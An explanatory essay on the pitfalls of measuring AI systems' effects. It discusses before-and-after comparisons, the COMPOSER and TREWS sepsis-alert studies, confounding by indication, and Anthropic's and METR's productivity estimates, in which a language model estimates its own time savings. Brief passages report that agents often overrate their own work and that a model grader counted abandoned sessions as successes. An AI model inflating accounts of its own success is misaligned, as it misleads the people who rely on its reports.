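T is time, T0 is the launch date, and X is 0 before the launch and 1 after it. β0 is the starting level, β1 is the existing trend, β2 is the sudden change at launch, and β3 is the change in slope. For the support team, β1 is one point a month and both β2 and β3 are zero, so the estimated effect of the launch is correctly zero instead of 12 points.

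Analysts should decide in advance whether they expect a sudden change, a new slope or both. Otherwise, they can pick whichever makes the system look best. They also have to account for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, because treating 24 months as 24 independent observations usually makes the result look more certain than it is.

The equation can't separate the system's effect from the effect of anything else that changed on the same date. Langer and colleagues describe a vendor that cites a drop in readmissions among heart-failure patients. When the system launched, the insurer also started combining the bill for a readmission with the bill for the original stay, so readmissions no longer appear in the payment records. The time series would show a sudden drop at launch even if just as many patients returned to hospital.

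### The COMPOSER evaluation

COMPOSER is a deep-learning model that predicts sepsis from patients' electronic records. Nurses in two emergency departments began receiving its alerts in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024), which came before the San Diego feedback trial, compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it.

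Hospital mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 1.1, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The study's main result was a larger fall of 1.9 points, or 17%, based on comparing the 9.5% with a modelled baseline of 11.4%.

To build this baseline, they used a Bayesian structural time-series model, which analysts often use to measure the effect of advertising. They fitted it to monthly mortality before the launch, with a trend that could drift over time and adjustments for season, how busy the departments were, hospital, and patients' age, sex, other illnesses, COVID infections and degree of organ failure. They then entered the actual values of these factors after the launch to project what mortality would have been if the earlier patterns had continued. The 95% interval for the projection ran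 from 9.8% to 13.0%, and the observed rate was just below this range.

A higher baseline is reasonable because the post-launch months ran from December to April, and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter, so the raw comparison may have hidden a benefit. But 1.1 of the 1.9 points come from the model's adjustment rather than from an observed fall in deaths. The earlier data included one complete December-to-April season and most of another, both during the pandemic. If those winters were unusually deadly in ways the listed factors did not capture, the baseline was too high.

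The method can adjust for a steady trend, a regular seasonal pattern and measured changes in the mix of patients. Regression to the mean in individual patients was not a concern either, because the study compared all sepsis patients in the two periods rather than comparing flagged patients with their own past. But no model of this kind can remove the effect of an unmeasured change that coincided with the launch. Boussina and colleagues said that no other improvement projects were under way, but the alerts came with extra training and frequent feedback for nurses, and preparation had begun in May 2022. At best, the estimate is for the alerts, training and feedback together. Both departments used the alerts, so the study had no untreated department for comparison, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

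The alerts may also have changed who counted as a sepsis patient. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt staff to order both. The number of sepsis patients rose from about 7.2 a day to 7.9. If some of the extra patients had milder infections that staff would previously have treated less aggressively, the death rate would have fallen even if the alerts saved no one. But winter may also explain the increase, and average severity at diagnosis was about the same in both periods, which counts against the idea that the extra patients had milder infections.

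The measured changes in care seem too small to account for the estimated fall in deaths. Completion of the sepsis bundle rose by 5 percentage points. Based on Milano and colleagues' figures for the bundle and survival, that would reduce mortality by about 0.13 points, a fifteenth of the estimate. The share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose by only 1.8 points. If the alerts caused the whole reduction, they must have worked mainly in other ways, perhaps by speeding up treatment that would have met the deadline anyway.

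*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) rated the study at moderate risk of bias, mainly because it had no concurrent control group. The study is reasonable evidence that deaths were lower than the earlier pattern would predict, but weaker evidence that COMPOSER was the reason.

### When a before-and-after comparison is defensible

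A simple before-and-after comparison works when the outcome would otherwise have stayed the same, as with a software bug that nobody else is going to fix. For outcomes that vary, the operator needs a long, stable series of earlier measurements, all recorded in the same way, and an effect that is large compared with the usual variation. The launch date should also not depend on recent results. If a company installs an AI agent in response to its worst month in two years, the next month will probably be better even if the agent has no effect.

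When a system selects extreme cases, the operator can apply the same selection rule to records from before the launch and see how those cases fared without help. In the earlier example, this would show admissions falling from 6 to 4, and the operator could use 4 as the baseline. This baseline accounts for regression to the mean but not for other changes between the two periods. The *Hotspotters Project*, a Dutch trial of care for people with problems in several areas of life, includes a similar check. Its stepped rollout has a waiting period of two to eight months, during which researchers can measure how much care use falls on its own.

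An untreated comparison series from the same period protects against both problems, if the operator selects its cases in the same way as the treated cases and the two series would have moved together without the intervention. The operator subtracts the change in the untreated series from the change in the treated one. In Camden, the treated series fell by 37.7 points, but subtracting the change in the untreated series gives a rise of 0.6 points.

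Adding a comparison group also weakened the case for CHARTWatch, an AI warning system on an internal medicine ward in Toronto. The headline of Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) put the reduction at 26%. The underlying study, by Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024), included a comparison group. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of such studies, the before-and-after estimate for mortality was favourable, but the estimate that used the comparison group was imprecise and compatible with no effect. CHARTWatch may well have saved lives, but the hospital had much less evidence for this than its headline suggested.

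## When the AI estimates how things would have gone without it

Past records can serve as a baseline only if somebody measured the same outcome before the system was introduced, and most office work was never measured this way. When an assistant helps someone write a memo in 15 minutes, there is no record of how long the memo would have taken without the assistant. Some companies and researchers now have a language model read the conversation and estimate that time. Analysts also use statistical models as baselines when they compare policies, but those models learn from recorded outcomes, whereas a language model relies on general knowledge of how long work takes.

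The claimed time saving is the estimated time without AI minus the time with it, so overestimating the time without AI makes the AI look better.

### Anthropic's 100,000 conversations

A prominent example is Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Researchers at the company, which makes Claude, sampled 100,000 conversations from its chat service and had Claude answer two questions about each. One was how many hours a competent professional would need for the work that the assistant had done, given the right skills, background information and tools. The other was how many minutes the user had spent, including time to read, think and check. The saving is then

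time saved = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

Claude estimated both how long each task would have taken without AI and how long it took with AI. On average, it estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes without AI and that its help shortened them by about 80%. The estimated saving was only 20% for checking diagnostic images. At the other extreme, Claude estimated that users finished some curriculum work in 11 minutes that would have taken 4.5 hours without AI.

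The researchers then extrapolated to the US economy. They matched the conversations to O*NET, a catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation, and took the logarithm of each task's speed-up. They weighted it by the task's share of working time in the occupation, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of all US wages. Tasks that did not appear in the sample counted as no gain. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, summarises the calculation as roughly

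0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 0.18

Here 0.11 is the wage-weighted share of tasks for which people regularly use Claude, and 5 is the speed-up from saving 80% of the time on a task. If adoption takes ten years, labour productivity grows by an extra 1.8% a year, which would double its recent growth rate. Anthropic presented this as an exploration of current usage rather than a forecast, since models will improve and adoption may be uneven.

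### What the validation covered

The researchers first checked whether Claude gave similar answers when they reworded the question. It did, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between the logarithms of the estimates. This rules out a lot of random noise, but a model can make the same mistake under every wording.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how long 1,000 software tasks had taken, using tasks for which developers had tracked their time. The log correlation between estimated and actual times was 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers' own estimates, so Claude's estimates accounted for about 21% of the variation in log times and the developers' for about 45%. The gap was smaller for ranking tasks by length, with rank correlations of 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers. Claude had only the title and description of each task, while the developers knew the code, so it may do better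 when it can read a whole conversation.

Neither correlation shows whether the estimates are right on average. If Claude doubled every estimate, the correlations would stay the same, but the estimated time savings would double. For a task estimated to take 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it, the savings would rise from 72 minutes to 144.

| True time without AI | True time with AI | True saving |
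|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 18 minutes | 80% |
| 45 minutes | 18 minutes | 60% |
| 90 minutes | 36 minutes | 60% |
| 45 minutes | 36 minutes | 20% |

In the test on software tasks, Claude's time estimates tended to be too high overall, although it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. This gives some reason to worry that its estimates of unaided times in the main study are also too high. If those times were half as long as estimated, the economic calculation would become 0.11 × ln(2.5), and the extra growth would fall from 1.8% to about 1.0% a year.

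The test did not cover the time people spend with AI. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude can't see what happens after a conversation ends, when the user may check the answer, correct it or start again in another session. Earlier randomised trials mostly found smaller savings. Anthropic lists results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one negative result.

In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million conversations and accounted for failure. Claude judged that 67% of the chats and 49% of the requests sent directly by other companies' software had succeeded. Multiplying each task's gain by its success rate lowered the estimated extra growth from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for chats and 1.0 for direct requests. These success rates may be too high, because agents often overrate their own work.

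The adjustment also treats a failed attempt as saving no time, when it may add time. If the user has to do the whole of the earlier 90-minute task by hand after a failure, a 67% success rate gives an average time of 18 + 0.33 × 90, or about 48 minutes. That is a speed-up of 1.9, while Anthropic's adjustment would give 2.9.

The January report's estimate before the adjustment was again 1.8 points, but this does not independently confirm the earlier result. Anthropic included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations and, according to a note, chose that cut-off because it reproduced the earlier result. Including tasks that appeared as few as 15 times would have given about 5 points a year. The estimate also ranged from 0.7 to 2.6 points depending on how easily workers were assumed to switch between tasks.

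### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Even a perfect estimate of how long a task would take without AI can be the wrong baseline. If a researcher asks an AI agent for an interactive dashboard that would have taken two days to build by hand, the agent has saved two days only if the researcher would otherwise have built it. If not, the benefit is whatever the dashboard is worth, which may be very little. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy.

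This is a case of task substitution, the tendency to move towards work that AI speeds up. In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. When AI reduces a code change to one hour, the engineer goes from finishing 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change per day to finishing 4 of each. There are three reasonable ways to express the gain.

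| What the factor compares | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the old day's work, before and after | 8 ÷ 4.8 | 1.67 |
| Value of a day's work, after and before | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 |
| Time for the new day's work, without and with AI | 24 ÷ 8 | 3.00 |

The middle row assumes that value is the square root of documents times code changes, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, derive the same ordering from a general model in which people divide their time to produce the most value. The ordering can fail if people misjudge where AI helps them, because they will then spend more time on the wrong tasks.

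A transcript contains only the new work, so a model reading it can estimate only the largest of the three factors. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by weighting its results with the O*NET tasks, which describe jobs as they were before AI. METR objects that substitution also happens within a task. "Writing memos" is a single O*NET item, but people may bring Claude the memos that it can speed up fivefold and write the rest themselves. In principle, the work in the conversations could get much faster with almost no gain in value.

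### METR's coding transcripts

In a study published in February 2026, METR tried the method on its own staff, using 5,305 transcripts that seven technical employees had produced in one month with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One language model summarised each transcript, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. The study measured the time spent with AI without a model, by counting every ten-minute window in which the person had typed a message.

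The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 times for one employee to about 13 times for another. For several reasons, the study describes these figures as a soft upper bound on how much AI raised each person's productivity.

One source of overestimation is task substitution, where people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. In a record of eight code changes by one employee, such work made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. If the same share applied to someone with an estimated tenfold speed-up, removing that work from the baseline would reduce the speed-up to 5.3, though this overcorrects if the extra work had some value. An internal survey at Anthropic found that 27% of its employees' Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise.

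People also choose to use the agent for tasks that suit it, and the transcripts leave out everything else they do. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with the agent, at a speed-up of 4, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the coding would take 16 hours and the meetings would still take 4, so the researcher does 20 hours of work in 8, an overall speed-up of 2.5.

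That arithmetic is correct, but it describes the new day's work. If the researcher also spent half of each eight-hour day coding before AI, those four hours of coding now take one, and the old day's work takes five hours instead of eight, a factor of only 1.6. The square-root formula for value would give 2.

Specialisation also inflates the baseline. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would take, but people mostly work on code they know unusually well. If the engineer would need six hours and the person who wrote the program only three, the estimated speed-up is twice the real one.

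The model often counted abandoned sessions as successes when the user hadn't objected. Its instructions were to give no credit if the agent failed and the user left, but also to treat a change of subject without complaint as a success. The model also read each transcript separately, so it could credit the same work twice if someone gave up and tried again in a new session.

The study compared the model's estimates of the unaided time with 34 human estimates. The log correlation was 0.83, but the model's estimates typically differed from the human ones by a factor of two or three, and most were longer. This correlation isn't comparable to Claude's 0.46, because Anthropic used tracked times and METR used people's guesses. When METR asked several employees how much faster the agent had made them, they all gave lower figures than the model had estimated.

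The bound is soft because some errors could be in the opposite direction. For example, an employee might gain even more from AI outside Claude Code, although the author thought this unlikely for these seven people.

### What the randomised trials found

People's own guesses are a poor standard, as METR found in a randomised trial in early 2025. According to *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026), 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects and could use AI tools on half of them. They predicted that the tools would shorten their tasks by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers lost time writing prompts, waiting for answers and cleaning up code that did not fit their projects.

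The developers also overestimated their own speed, by an average of 40 percentage points relative to the effect METR measured. They had done the work themselves and still mistook a slowdown for a speedup, so agreement with human estimates is weak evidence that a model's baseline is right.

The slowdown result is now out of date. It came from a small group of developers working on projects they knew well, with tools such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and current agents can do far more. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new recruits (interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer).

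METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had chosen not to submit some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

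Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work. AI would save 5% of the time on 60 of those hours and half the time on the other 40, for a total of 23 hours. If the developer submits only the first 60 hours of work to the trial, the measured saving is 5% instead of 23%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, even when done properly, because it applies only to the tasks the developer submitted.

A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), offers some support for this explanation. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the missing tasks were more like the second group, including them would have raised the average. The data can't show by how much, because developers were most likely to withhold the tasks they expected AI to shorten the most.

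Other problems arose after the assignment. Some developers didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long the AI-assisted task had taken. A trial that times one task at a time can miss the benefit of running several agents at once. In METR's transcripts, the employee with the highest speed-up averaged more than two main agents at a time.

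Transcripts leave out the work that people do without AI, while the follow-up trial left out work that they refuse to do without it. The true effect need not lie between the two results, because they come from different people and tasks, and even the trial's intervals include a possible slowdown.

### Evidence from later in 2026

People's estimates of how much AI helps them depend on the question they are asked. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. This gap is consistent with people counting extra tasks as time saved, although the value estimates may also be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the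 public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Counting output doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it brings back the problem of proxy outcomes. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with this inference, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code without a matching increase in new software releases.

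METR has also changed its experimental design. In the pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design prevented participants from withholding tasks and didn't require anyone to give up AI. However, because the comparison was with an older model, the result measures the gain from upgrading rather than the gain from having AI at all.

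In its June report, Anthropic (2026) wrote that transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI", and added a survey of users. A typical chat that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of messages, but a typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt, which gives a model very little evidence of how long the person spent on the work.

### Correcting a model's baseline

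Model-made baselines can still show roughly which kinds of task take longer, especially when an analyst averages over many conversations. They can also track change if the analyst keeps the same model and prompt and checks that people still bring similar tasks. Between two of its reports, Anthropic switched to a newer Claude model for classifying conversations, and a switch like that can be mistaken for a real change in what is being measured.

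To state the AI's effect, an operator needs some recorded times. The operator could draw 100 tasks at random from those that staff bring to the AI and pay people with the same experience to do them without it. The operator has to choose the tasks because the developers in METR's study avoided the slow ones when they could choose. If the model estimated 150 hours for these tasks and they take 90, its baselines for this kind of work are too long by a factor of 1.67, and a claimed fivefold speed-up becomes threefold. The operator also needs to check the time taken with AI, including the time spent reviewing and repairing its work.

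The operator should also ask staff, before they start a task, whether they would do it without AI. If 27% of the remaining baseline hours are for tasks they would not have done, and we count that work as worthless, the speed-up falls from 3 to about 2.2. If staff spend only half of the day on AI-assisted tasks, the speed-up for the whole day is about 1.6.

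## Confounding by indication and who gets the intervention

An operator who has neither old records nor a model's guess for comparison can use cases from the same period that did not get the intervention. But a person or rule chose which cases got it, usually for reasons that also affect the outcome.

In a hypothetical hospital, 40% of patients with the severe form of an illness die without treatment, compared with 10% of those with the mild form. A treatment cuts each rate by a quarter, to 30% and 7.5%. Doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients, so 80% of treated patients have the severe form, compared with 20% of untreated patients.

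| | Severe cases | Deaths with treatment | Deaths without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 80% | 25.5% (observed) | 34% |
| Untreated patients | 20% | 12% | 16% (observed) |

The treatment saved 8.5 of every 100 patients who got it, but an analyst who sees only the two observed figures would conclude that it killed 9.5 of every 100.

Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication: the reasons for giving a treatment also predict the outcome. With only two kinds of patient, the death rates of the two groups would differ, even if nobody got the treatment, by

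starting gap = (severe share of treated − severe share of untreated) × (severe death rate − mild death rate)

where both death rates are the rates without treatment. Here the starting gap is 0.6 × 30, or 18 points. The treatment removes 8.5 of them and leaves the 9.5 that the analyst sees.

Olli Miettinen gave the classic account of the problem in *The Need for Randomization in the Study of Intended Effects* (1983). Doctors can't consider an unforeseen side effect when they choose who gets a drug, so researchers may be able to measure it from ordinary records with little bias. The intended benefit is much harder to measure from the same records because doctors prescribe with it in mind.

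Confounding by indication can even make poor care look protective. In *The role of 'confounding by indication' in assessing the effect of quality*, de Koning, Klazinga and colleagues (2005) had experts grade the preventive care that Dutch family doctors had given to 86 patients with high blood pressure, 28 of whom later had a stroke. The experts found shortcomings in the care of 57% of the stroke patients and 69% of the others, an odds ratio of 0.60. The stroke patients had more risk factors to begin with (an average of 6.1, against 4.4), and patients with more risk factors tended to get better care, perhaps because they saw their doctors more often.

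Adjusting for the number of risk factors moved the odds ratio to 0.82, which is still below 1 and in the wrong direction. With so few patients, the result is compatible with a large effect either way (the interval runs from 0.29 to 2.30). The researchers reasonably suggested that the adjustment might have fallen short because doctors did not know the family history of heart disease for 56% of the patients, and an analyst can't adjust for a risk factor that nobody recorded.

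Warnings about confounding by indication are now routine in drug research. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement* (Langan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), a reporting guideline, lists it among the alternative explanations researchers should discuss for their findings, along with "healthy adherer" bias, which is more relevant to how companies evaluate AI products.

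### Responders and non-responders

Comparing the sickest patients with the rest usually understates an intervention's benefit. But many operators compare people who responded to the system with people who did not, which often overstates the benefit.

Suppose an alert has no effect on anyone. Some patients have a recognisable form of the illness and die at a rate of 10%. Others have an obscure form, perhaps because they are frail or have several conditions, and die at a rate of 25%. Staff tend to respond promptly when the alert matches what they can already see, so 80% of the patients who get a prompt response are recognisable cases, compared with 40% of those who get a late one. Mortality is therefore 13% after a prompt response and 19% after a late one. A report could truthfully state that mortality was almost a third lower when staff acted on the alert in time.

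The formula for the starting gap multiplies a 40-point difference in the mix of patients by a 15-point difference in risk, which gives the same 6 points. The gap can have the opposite sign if staff hurry most for patients close to death, and the responders will then look worse than they should.

The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial of drugs for men who had survived a heart attack, produced the best-known example of this bias. In 1980 its researchers reported five-year mortality separately for men who took at least 80% of their capsules and men who took fewer.

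| | Took at least 80% | Took less | All men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate (a cholesterol drug) | 15.0% | 24.6% | 20.0% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.3% | 20.9% |

Men who faithfully took placebo capsules did just as well as men who faithfully took clofibrate. Something else about these men, such as better health or more careful habits, must therefore explain most of the difference between them and the men who didn't take their capsules faithfully. Without the placebo row, clofibrate would seem to save about one in ten of the men who took it. Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial reduced the gap in the placebo group only from about 13 percentage points to about 9.

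This is the healthy-adherer effect, and it was visible because the trial had a placebo group. A company that studies its own usage logs has no such group, so its report on "engaged" users contains only the top row.

Time can create a similar gap even if responders and non-responders are the same kind of people. Imagine that 1,000 heart patients join a 12-week AI coaching programme that does nothing, and that five of them die every week for 40 weeks. By week 12, 60 have died and half of the 940 survivors have completed the programme. Over the next 28 weeks, 70 of the 470 completers die, as do 70 of the 470 other survivors. Mortality is 14.9% among completers and 24.5% (130 out of 530) among everyone else, because the 60 people who died early could not complete the programme and so count as non-completers.

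Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because a completer cannot have died during the weeks it took to complete. The analyst can easily remove it here by counting deaths in both groups only from week 12, which gives both a mortality of 14.9%. The same bias can arise whenever a case has to last for some time to count as a success. For example, customers who "adopted the assistant within 90 days" cannot have cancelled before adopting it.

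### The TREWS dispute

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University and sold by Bayesian Health. It monitors electronic records and prompts a clinician to confirm or reject possible cases of sepsis. A 2022 study in *Nature Medicine*, led by Roy Adams, reported results from five hospitals that used it.

The study analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the alert had flagged before their first dose of antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them. After adjustment for differences in age, illness and test results, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among these patients than among the rest (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

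TREWS was running for all 6,877 patients, so the study compared two kinds of response to the alert rather than hospitals with and without it. Septic patients whom TREWS had not flagged had lower unadjusted mortality than those whose alerts were promptly confirmed, so using the unflagged patients as the baseline would have made the alert look harmful.

That observation comes from Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), who tested the study's design on a simulated alert in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*. They used old emergency-department records from San Diego and Atlanta. For each patient, they flipped a virtual coin repeatedly from the time of arrival and counted the first head as the alert. Doctors often order a lactate blood test when they suspect sepsis. Of the patients who had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L by the time of the alert, the researchers assigned 60%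 to the study group. They put everyone else in the control group.

| | Study group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego, deaths | 3.3% of 658 | 6.4% of 2,745 |
| San Diego, median time to antibiotics | 2.2 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Atlanta, deaths | 3.6% of 1,614 | 5.1% of 5,942 |
| Atlanta, median time to antibiotics | 1.7 hours | 3.3 hours |

No clinician had seen an alert, so the alerts could not have caused any of these differences. Adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses, organ failure and the lactate level did not remove the mortality gap. The gap disappeared only when the researchers adjusted for whether a patient had a lactate result at all, a sign that staff were already looking for sepsis.

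Like the placebo in the Coronary Drug Project, the coin flips have no effect on outcomes, so they prove that this kind of comparison can produce a large gap without a real effect. They can't show how much of the TREWS result arose this way, because that depends on how clinicians at the five hospitals actually behaved.

In *Addressing the 'coin flip model' and the role of 'process of care'*, Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) replied that clinicians would ignore an alert that fired at random, and that nobody had shown that real responses followed the lactate test so closely. They also repeated their analysis with new variables for the time of day, how busy the unit was, how many alerts it was getting, and whether and how recently staff had ordered a lactate test, a blood culture or fluids in the 24 hours before the alert.

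| Ordered before the alert | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| Blood culture | 70.1% | 51.4% |
| Fluids | 55.6% | 47.7% |

The critics correctly guessed that staff were already more suspicious about the patients in the promptly confirmed group. Adjusting for this and the other new variables reduced the mortality difference from 3.3 points to 2.7 (interval 1.1 to 4.5).

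The argument that clinicians would ignore a random alert seems irrelevant, because the bias depends only on whether promptly confirmed patients were different. The objection about lactate is much stronger. Under the 60% rule, everyone in the San Diego study group had a result above 1 mmol/L, compared with about 16% of the control group, a difference of 84 percentage points. At the TREWS hospitals, the difference in lactate orders was 9 points. Scaling down the 3.1-point San Diego gap in proportion gives about a third of a point, or about one point after allowing for the TREWS patients' roughly threefold higher mortality. On this rough calculation, lactate testing could explain some of the TREWS result but not most of it.

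Blood culture orders differed more, by almost 19 percentage points. For that difference alone to produce the original 3.3-point gap, mortality would have to be nearly 18 points higher among patients without a culture order than among patients with one. Such a large difference seems unlikely, since average mortality in the comparison group was about 18%.

Orders are an imperfect measure of suspicion, however. A nurse may be worried about a patient before anyone orders a test, and some doctors order cultures routinely. Suppose that, after all the adjustments, the share of easily recognisable cases still differed by 40 points between the two groups, as in the invented alert. A 7-point difference in risk between recognisable and obscure cases would then account for the remaining 2.7 points. Hospital records can't rule this out, and Adams and colleagues accept that a clinician's level of suspicion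 "cannot be directly measured".

Immortal time bias probably contributed little to the gap. The comparison group's deaths would include any patient who died within three hours of an unconfirmed alert, but roughly 100 of the 2,657 patients would have to have died this way to account for the whole gap.

Nemati and colleagues were right that the comparison can't establish a benefit, but their claim that it was "likely to be severely biased" is stronger than coin flips can support.

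### Prompt recognition and the effect of an alert

Even if adjustment made the 3.3 points a perfect measure of the benefit of prompt recognition, the effect of TREWS would still depend on how many patients it moved from late to prompt recognition. For 70% of the promptly confirmed patients, staff had ordered a blood culture before the alert fired. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) explains that the version studied waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, at clinicians' request. This delay should reduce false alarms, but it also gives staff more time to notice the illness themselves.

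If TREWS moved one flagged patient in five from late to prompt recognition, and prompt recognition lowers mortality by 3.3 points, the alert would lower mortality among flagged patients by about 0.7 points. That would still be valuable, but it is much less than 3.3 points and leaves out any harm. Nemati and colleagues point out that false alarms may distract staff and delay other evaluations. In that case, the system would worsen outcomes in the comparison group, which would make its benefit look larger.

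Both sides had something to gain, though that doesn't make either side's arithmetic wrong. Suchi Saria, who co-wrote the reply, founded and runs Bayesian Health. Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded Healcisio, a startup from the University of California San Diego. Their university also has a sepsis model, COMPOSER, which UC San Diego's *Study AI surveillance tool successfully helps to predict sepsis saves lives* promoted based on the before-and-after study discussed earlier.

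In their 2026 review of AI decision support, Taj and colleagues rated the TREWS study at serious risk of bias, the worst rating of the three non-randomised studies they included. Their main reason was confounding, since how promptly clinicians confirm an alert may depend on how clear the diagnosis is, how the illness is developing and how well staffed the shift is.

Randomised trials of other sepsis alerts make some benefit plausible. In an American trial with 598 patients, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In a Thai trial, the median was 46 minutes with an AI alert and 50 with a conventional one. Neither trial was large enough to measure an effect on mortality.

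### What the regulator saw

On 12 May 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, had cleared its sepsis device. The FDA (2026) cleared it on 30 April, finding it "substantially equivalent" to Sepsis ImmunoScore, a risk score already on the market.

The company's announcement also stated that sepsis patients are "18% less likely to die in the hospital" when clinicians act on its alerts in time, and cited the 2022 study. The summary of the FDA application, which Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) reproduces, gives no mortality results. The clinical evidence in the summary is a test of how well the device detected sepsis in old records from 7,732 hospital visits at four hospitals. A reader of the announcement could easily assume that the FDA had also assessed the mortality claim.

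In that test, the device flagged 185 of 233 visits by patients with sepsis within the relevant 24 hours, or 79.4%. The company had aimed for a confidence interval entirely above 80%, but the interval ran from 74.2% to 84.6%. The FDA accepted the device anyway, based on its overall performance. The device raised no flag in 89.5% of visits without sepsis. Of its 1,895 flags, 11.7% were correct, in a population where about 3% of visits involved sepsis.

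These figures are respectable for a hard detection problem, but they measure accuracy rather than patient outcomes. The FDA often clears AI devices on such evidence. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

The 18% figure became a stronger claim as others repeated it. Two days after the announcement, HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026) reported that sepsis mortality had fallen by 18% "across broader use in the United States", but cited no study of such a fall. Scientific American had earlier called the 2022 research a "trial", as did a commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, although the research was not randomised.

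Hospitals are also producing new figures by comparing responders with non-responders. A chief medical officer at MemorialCare, a Californian health system, claimed a 3.6-point fall in mortality "when providers engage" with the alert, according to *Bayesian Health is doing sepsis AI* (2026). In September, Bayesian Health announced that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had approved an additional payment for the device.

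### Learning software and the pupils who use it

Makers of learning software often recommend a weekly amount of practice and then report the improvement among pupils who reached it. Laurence Holt described this pattern in *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), an article about online maths programmes named after the small share of pupils who use such programmes as recommended.

Pupils who practise every week would probably have learned more than their classmates anyway. Suppose a programme has no effect, and conscientious pupils gain 12 points on a test over the year while others gain 8. If 70% of the pupils who use the programme as recommended are conscientious, compared with 30% of the rest, the two groups gain an average of 10.8 and 9.2 points. The vendor can then report that pupils who used the programme as recommended made 17% more progress.

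Matching pupils on last year's test score may not help, because two pupils with the same score can have very different habits. The pupil's teacher matters too. A teacher who makes sure the whole class logs in each week is probably well organised in other ways. A pupil who misses two months of school will fall short of the recommended hours and learn less, whatever the software does.

The claim would be of little use to a school even if the effect were entirely causal. If 5% of pupils use a programme as recommended and it raises their scores by 0.3 standard deviations, while doing nothing for anyone else, the average score across the school rises by 0.015 standard deviations. A head teacher deciding whether to buy the programme needs to know that average gain, or have a credible plan for getting many more pupils to use the programme as recommended.

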